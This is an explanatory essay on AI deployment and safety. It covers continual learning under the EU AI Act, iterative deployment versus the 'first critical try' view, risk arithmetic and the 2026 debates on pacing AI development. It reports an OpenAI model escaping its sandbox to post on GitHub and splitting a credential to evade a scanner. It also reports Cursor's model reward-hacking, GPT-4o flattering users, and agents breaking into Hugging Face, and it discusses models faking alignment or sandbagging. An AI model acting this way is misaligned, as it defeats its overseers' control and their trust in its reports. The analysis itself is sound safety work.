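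The European Union's AI Act also covers learning after release, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Article 15 requires developers to eliminate the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and to address any loops that remain. For example, a hiring program might learn from the performance reviews of the people it selects. If it wrongly rejects applicants from one college, it gets no data on how they would have performed, so nothing corrects the mistake. The employer could check for such mistakes by interviewing a random sample of rejected applicants. Article 15 also requires suitable protection against attempts to manipulate training data, which is relevant to any system that learns from the public.

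Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. For a system that continues to learn, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the technical documentation at the first assessment. This resembles the FDA's predetermined change control plan, although the Act gives less detail about what the provider must document. For many high-risk systems, the provider does the assessment itself, so no outside body checks whether the planned changes are too broad.

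None of these duties applies yet. The EU has postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as lifts. The rules on learning systems would rarely apply to a general chatbot like ChatGPT, because ordinary conversation isn't a high-risk use.

### What each design gives up

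The cautious design is to freeze each version, test it, and release it first to a few users, then to everyone if nothing goes wrong. The developer keeps the previous version as a fallback. Test results remain valid until the next update, and every user gets the same model. Gabe Goodhart, an architect at IBM, told his company's magazine that static weights help build trust, because what worked yesterday should work today.

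In return, users must accept a system that doesn't learn from its mistakes between updates. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of a coding assistant that makes the same mistake in a company's software after a hundred corrections. Conditions may also change faster than developers release new versions. The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don’t learn on their own* summarises a paper by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik, who object that today's systems need teams of experts to retrain them whenever they fail in new circumstances. Notes saved by the system can fill some of the gap, but Shao and colleagues' coding agent became less safe because of its notes, even though its weights were frozen. A system that can write freely to its own memory can therefore still change after its developer freezes the model.

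A staged release also protects people only if someone is watching for the right problem. OpenAI first tried its update on a small group, whose approval encouraged the company to go ahead.

The alternative is to let a system learn in use but limit how far it can change. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests setting a maximum distance from the tested version, retesting the system when it reaches that limit, and logging every update in detail. Pacchiardi and colleagues also propose automatically pausing the system or returning it to an earlier state when its development becomes hard to predict.

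The limit on how far a system's performance may fall has to be measured from the version that passed the full tests. Suppose a system refuses 99% of dangerous requests, and each update lowers its refusal rate by 1% of its current value. Every new version looks almost as safe as the one before, but after 50 updates the system refuses only about 60%. With an update every five hours, that would take less than 11 days.

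Testing takes far more work if each copy learns separately. Showing that a tea robot scalds somebody in no more than one pour in 100 takes about 300 pours without a scald, by the rule of three from the discussion of clean records. Testing a million robots that had each learned different habits would take 300 million, and the robots would keep changing in the meantime. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose letting copies learn from simulated users before release, testing them at intervals, and training a monitor to predict from a copy's history how it will behave later. They acknowledge that this may fail, since tiny differences in experience might grow into large differences in behaviour. No number of good outcomes in the simulation can rule out a danger, though one bad outcome is enough to prove that it exists.

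Harmful changes are also harder to undo. If a bad note causes the trouble, its owner can delete it. But nobody knows how to reliably remove a single lesson from the weights, so the developer has to restore an earlier version and lose the useful lessons learned since. If the system got worse gradually, the developer may not know which version was the last good one.

Cursor's method falls between the two designs. Cursor tests each new version of Composer before release, and the model learns from real users within hours. In a comparison on live users, the retrained model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. The model also learned to avoid penalties in unintended ways. At first, Cursor excluded attempts with incorrect tool use from the training data, so the model learned to issue a broken command when it was likely to fail at a task. Later it learned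 to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed both habits and corrected the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are more likely than a simulation to expose this kind of reward hacking, because people with work to do will notice it. That is plausible for code, which either runs or doesn't, but less so for advice, since many of the people GPT-4o flattered gave it a thumbs-up. A short release cycle also leaves little time to notice mistakes. OpenAI needed about two days to recognise its mistake after the update reached everyone, and a company that released a version every five hours could have built nine more on top of it by then.

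So it would make sense to let a system learn some things and not others. The tearoom owner might let her robot learn how full each guest likes the cup, but set the maximum water temperature with a thermostat that learning can't change. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes dividing AI models in a similar way, into stable parts that hold safe behaviour and flexible parts that learn. But in current language models the same weights do both jobs, and there is no mature method for checking whether a safeguard still works after an update.

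## Can developers learn from failure if one failure could be final?

Developers who freeze a model before release still learn from how people use it and what it gets wrong, and they apply those lessons to the next one. Companies that practice iterative deployment do this deliberately, releasing systems in stages and correcting them based on what they learn at each stage. This works only if people survive the mistakes. Some researchers believe that a sufficiently capable AI system could kill everyone or permanently take control of the world, and after that nobody could correct the next version.

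The agents in Plaut and colleagues' theorems could ask a mentor who already knew which actions were fatal. AI developers have no such mentor, because nobody has built the dangerous system before. They have weaker systems, but researchers disagree about how much developers can learn from them.

### The case for learning from each release

OpenAI's 2025 statement *How we think about safety and alignment* makes the answer depend on how AI progresses. OpenAI used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people, to arrive in one leap. Developers who expect a leap can prepare for it only by treating today's systems as more dangerous than they look. OpenAI says it did this in 2019, when it held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It now expects AGI to be one point in a series of gradually improving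 systems. In that case, it says, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety," because developers can make each system safer by studying the one before.

OpenAI hopes to learn from real use how people misuse its models, and to give society time to adapt while the models are still fairly weak. Its earlier statement, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, also supports releasing less powerful versions first, so that the company avoids having only "one shot to get it right". In the 2025 statement, OpenAI also concedes that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones. If a future model's risks outweighed its benefits, OpenAI might test it only in secure settings, limit it to trusted users, or release the model's outputs instead of the model itself.

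Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, disputed the company's account of GPT-2. According to Fortune (2025), he pointed out that OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step, just as its present philosophy recommends. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, adds that the fears about GPT-2 look silly only in hindsight. OpenAI didn't know whether the model was dangerous, and releasing it in stages let the company find out while it could still stop.

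OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a more recent example of what real use can reveal. It describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods, which OpenAI first released only to some of its staff. One task came from a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, but the contest's instructions ask for results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. To follow the contest's instructions, the model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, got out and posted its work on GitHub. In another task, a scanner stopped it from using an access credential, so it split the credential into two pieces that the scanner didn't recognise and rejoined them later.

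OpenAI's tests had caught neither kind of behaviour. The company paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that examines the whole series of actions instead of one action at a time. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than the old ones, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and concluded that no fixed set of tests can cover everything a model will do.

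In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano argues more broadly that researchers can learn a lot about alignment from weaker systems by ordinary trial and error. He says they can already build small models that fail in relevant ways and can test whether they understand what happens inside them. He was replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for two decades that advanced AI would probably kill everyone.

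### The case that trial and error runs out

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. He argued that people can't handle such risks in the usual way, by seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it, because the first failure would leave nobody in a position to learn. They would have to foresee the danger and pay to prevent it. He doubted that existing institutions would be good at this, since they developed in response to disasters that people survived.

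In 2022, Yudkowsky applied this to AI with the phrase "first critical try", meaning the first time developers run a system capable enough to kill everyone if its goals are wrong. He accepted that developers can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems beforehand. But their safety methods, tested only where failure was survivable, will then have to work where it isn't. He thought people could solve the problem in about a hundred years with unlimited retries.

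Yudkowsky also expected many of the problems to stay hidden until late. He thought very capable systems would be the first to behave well only because they had worked out that their developers would otherwise change them. If this problem emerges about midway through the sequence of alignment problems, roughly half of the others will first appear in systems that already have a motive to hide them.

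Yudkowsky and Nate Soares develop the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare the task to building a space probe. Engineers can test its parts on the ground for years, but after launch they can't reach it to repair whatever the tests missed.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that what he calls iterative design, which means building something, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it, can fail even without fast progress. It fails whenever people don't see what goes wrong. He imagines somebody who asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator and gets a design that works perfectly. The design can also easily be turned into a bomb, but the user never thought to ask about that, and no test of the generator would reveal it. Wentworth concludes that researchers should concentrate on the cases where iterative design fails, because where it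 works, ordinary engineering will probably solve the problem without them.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, argues in *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* that developers don't have to build a superintelligent AI to learn how to make one safe. If there is a decent chance that it would cause human extinction, MIRI says, they should wait until they know how to build one that wouldn't. They can make progress in the meantime, because scientists often use tested theories to predict things that nobody has yet built or observed.

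### How much of the lesson carries over

Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try. But he complains that Yudkowsky often moves from this to the much stronger claim that developers can learn nothing useful from failures before that try. Since Yudkowsky grants that weaker systems provide some information, they mainly disagree about how much of it will still apply to stronger systems.

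Christiano thinks, for instance, that researchers can deliberately create a system in the laboratory that only pretends to be aligned, and so study the problem early. Such a system would also hide other problems, but he thinks this matters less than it seems, because developers who can't stop the deception have lost anyway, and those who can will be able to see and study the other problems too. This reply is persuasive only if developers can tell whether they have stopped the deception, and if they have time left to deal with whatever they find next.

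The case of the model that posted its work on GitHub partly supports each side. The sandbox had also blocked earlier models, but they gave up before finding a way out, so tests on them couldn't have revealed the problem. Still, the problem was discovered in a model weak enough for OpenAI to pause and retrain.

A lesson is more likely to carry over if the next system is only slightly more capable. Christiano expects such small steps. He thinks AI systems will speed up AI research much as additional human researchers would, gradually getting better at it, and that any system able to overpower humanity will follow others that were nearly as impressive. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* argues that developers only need their methods to keep working through each step, such as the one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, rather than across the whole jump from GPT-3 to GPT-5.4. One commenter replied that small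 steps don't help if each one also makes the system better at getting round its safeguards, even if developers keep adding more.

Progress could also be gradual for years and then suddenly speed up. A comment on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* describes predictable improvement up to a system that can do research by itself, followed by a jump to superintelligence. Mowshowitz thinks that greater ability could make safety methods stop working at the same moment as it makes failures far more dangerous. Christiano himself may have become less confident that progress will be gradual. Another participant in the 2026 discussion reported that Christiano now gives only a 40% chance to a slow takeoff, meaning that the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one.

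People can learn from a clear warning only if they heed it. OpenAI's staff, for example, saw an early sign of the Hugging Face break-in two weeks before it happened and let the test run. Christiano is nearly as pessimistic as Yudkowsky about whether people will heed warnings. In most engineering, a company has to solve the basic problems before it has anything to sell. Christiano expects that AI companies will be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so their failures won't force them to solve it until it is too late. He thinks this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions, though not much harder for scientists.

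In 2016, Christiano suggested that he and Yudkowsky could at least agree that experiments would show which problems are hard. Yudkowsky (2016) replied that he was nervous about whether the evidence would come before the "mission-critical stage".

### One per cent, a hundred times

Some simple arithmetic shows why the disagreement matters so much. Call each new system that might cause a final disaster a trial. If the chance of disaster is p₁ on the first trial, p₂ on the second and so on, the chance of at least one disaster in n trials is

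1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × ... × (1 − pₙ)

The table gives the result for four ways in which the chance might change. They are illustrations and not estimates.

| Chance of disaster on each trial | Total after 10 trials | Total after 100 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1% every time | 10% | 63% |
| 1%, then 1/2 of 1%, 1/3 of 1%, 1/4 of 1% ... | 3% | 5% |
| 1%, then half as much each time | 2% | 2% |
| 0.01%, then twice as much each time | 10% | 100% |

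With a constant 1% chance of disaster per trial, disaster is more likely than not within 69 trials. If the chance halves each time, nearly all the danger lies in the first seven trials, and developers who get through those can continue indefinitely at little risk. In the second row, the chance falls too slowly, so the total risk reaches 13% after a million trials and keeps rising towards 100%. The total levels off below 100% only if the individual chances have a finite sum and none of them is 100%.

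People who favour iterative deployment expect something like the third row, because developers learn from each trial. Yudkowsky's argument fits the last row better, where early systems are too weak to do much harm but later ones aren't. A record without disasters can't show which view is right. The probability of ten safe trials in a row is between 90% and 98% in all four rows, so someone who starts by giving each row a 25% chance will end up giving each between 24% and 26%. If the last row is correct, the chance of disaster in the four trials after those ten is 92%.

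In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, rejects the picture of developers rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He argues that the size of the risk depends on how carefully they train and test each model, and he believes that good choices can make it very small. That is a fair objection to the first row, but choices can also increase the risk.

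The pace of development is one such choice. Suppose a model's chance of causing disaster depends on how many flaws it has and how likely each flaw is to be fatal. Each new model is more capable, which doubles the likelihood that a flaw is fatal, and each year of safety research halves the number of flaws. The first model has a 1% chance of causing disaster.

| Pace of development | Chance of disaster from one model to the next | Total over ten models |
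|---|---|---|
| One model every two years | Halves | 2% |
| One model a year | Stays the same | 10% |
| Two models a year | Rises by 41% | 55% |

With the same models and the same research, whether the risk falls or rises depends only on the pace. But the calculation assumes that a year of research is equally productive whatever models the researchers have. If most of the learning comes from studying new models, as OpenAI's statement suggests, slowing down also slows the learning.

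### What people concluded from 2026

Amodei used to think that slowing down would achieve little, for roughly that reason. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) says that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying them for alignment problems to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He considers today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that even an extra year or two to study them could greatly reduce the danger.

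He gives two reasons for changing his mind. He says AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it helps build its own successors. He was also alarmed by the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. They did little damage, but he thinks a more capable swarm with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. He fears that within six to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

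OpenAI was more hopeful about its own incidents. On 20 July it wrote that its experience with the long-running model had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment", and that it had seen no serious evasion of safeguards since it restored access several weeks earlier. This was a week after the break-in at Hugging Face and one day after OpenAI detected suspicious activity by its agents. The claim about safeguards covered only the renewed use of that one model, but the timing shows that a developer can believe it has learned from one failure while a related one is under way.

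Both sides could cite events from the rest of the year. OpenAI stopped training, published what had happened and changed its methods, and nobody is known to have been hurt. It noticed the September escape much sooner than the July one, but its containment had failed again. These events show that developers can survive and respond to failures at the present level of AI ability. Yudkowsky never denied that, so they are weak evidence about the systems he fears.

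Amodei would keep iterative deployment but give developers more time between steps. He proposes that outside evaluators work inside each AI company with much the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek similar agreements worldwide. Anthropic immediately committed to the first proposal. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and agreed "that we need to pace the frontier", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Shortly before, Altman had told employees that OpenAI was open to slowing down but that competitors might not want to coordinate, according to Devor's *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet ‘swarm’ threat*.

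In a July letter, 1,224 employees of leading AI developers had already raised the problem of coordination. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The employees didn't ask for an immediate slowdown, but they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI research, so that a slowdown would be possible if it became necessary.

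Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who also runs an AI company, endorsed Amodei's call but thought research itself was unlikely to slow. He thought companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. That would help prevent misuse by customers, but it would not have prevented the July break-in or the September escape, which both happened while OpenAI was still testing or training the models.

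The two most important governments, those of the United States and China, did not welcome the proposal. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold China back.

Others thought Amodei had asked for far too little. Shortly before Amodei's essay appeared, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that it and OpenAI were racing to build something that "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate* reports that Amodei told CNN he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, though he called Anthropic the most responsible company in the industry.

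Amodei's second essay, in November, made his disagreement with such critics plainer. He called a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because he believes developers can build AI safely. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Amodei asserts this last point without arguing for it. Mowshowitz accepts much of what developers say they have learned, agreeing that safeguards solve most of the practical problems with today's systems, apart from their economic and social effects. But he considers even the best current practice woefully inadequate for superintelligence.

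People who want a pause disagree about what to do without one. The writer Scott Alexander supports a coordinated global pause but objects to demanding that each careful company, employee or country stop alone, because if the race goes on, that leaves the work to people who worry less about safety. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, thinks that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. A company that stops alone reduces the number of trials only if its competitors don't run them instead, but it may also persuade others to stop.

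### Steps that nobody can take back

People who disagree about how the risk will change can still agree to demand more evidence before taking an irreversible step. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies this principle to choosing which dangers the company prepares for. A capability becomes a priority if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". The last criterion covers harms that happen too fast for anyone to react or that can't be repaired. OpenAI can hope to notice other harms and respond to them.

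However, a capability has to meet all five criteria. If a danger is irreversible but nobody can measure it yet, OpenAI puts the capability in a separate research category, without the same safeguards. In April 2025, that category included a model's ability to copy itself and adapt, to undermine its own safeguards, and to underperform on purpose in tests. These resemble the hidden problems that worry Yudkowsky and Wentworth. OpenAI said it was developing tests for these abilities.

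The framework also addresses irreversible harm that could happen before release. If a model reaches the "High" level of a tracked capability, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI needs them during development as well. But OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises to announce any such change and to ensure that overall risk doesn't rise meaningfully. This exception would apply when competition is pushing companies to risk irreversible harm, which is also when a rule about such harm is most useful.

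One of Amodei's proposals is to set legal speed limits on AI research to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without people. If Christiano is right that such systems will improve gradually, lawmakers will find it hard to say where the limit is.

The release of a model's weights is easier to identify as an irreversible step. While a company runs a model on its own computers, it can withdraw the model, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy that the company can't correct or delete. Mowshowitz therefore argues that a developer can responsibly move faster with models it can still switch off. OpenAI says that anyone considering the release of weights should ask how a malicious user might modify the model, including by further training. For example, a developer who relies on the model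 refusing dangerous requests has to assume that somebody will train it to comply.

Even a small disclosure can be impossible to undo. OpenAI quickly closed the entry that its model had posted on GitHub, but other contestants had already read it. Several later records built on the method, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 adopted it and credited the source. The leaked method was a useful trick for training small models, so nobody was harmed.

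Published weights also have real benefits. Outside researchers can study the model closely, and users needn't fear that the company will withdraw it. Often the choice is between publishing now and publishing after a period in which the company runs the model itself. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a hidden flaw that would cause £1 billion of harm if the weights were public, and that waiting a year costs £10 million in lost benefits. Immediate release then has an expected cost of £50 million. If a year of monitored use would reveal 80% of such flaws before they did much damage, waiting reduces the expected cost to £20 million, with £10 million from the delay and £10 million from undetected flaws. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the year would reveal more than 20% of such flaws.
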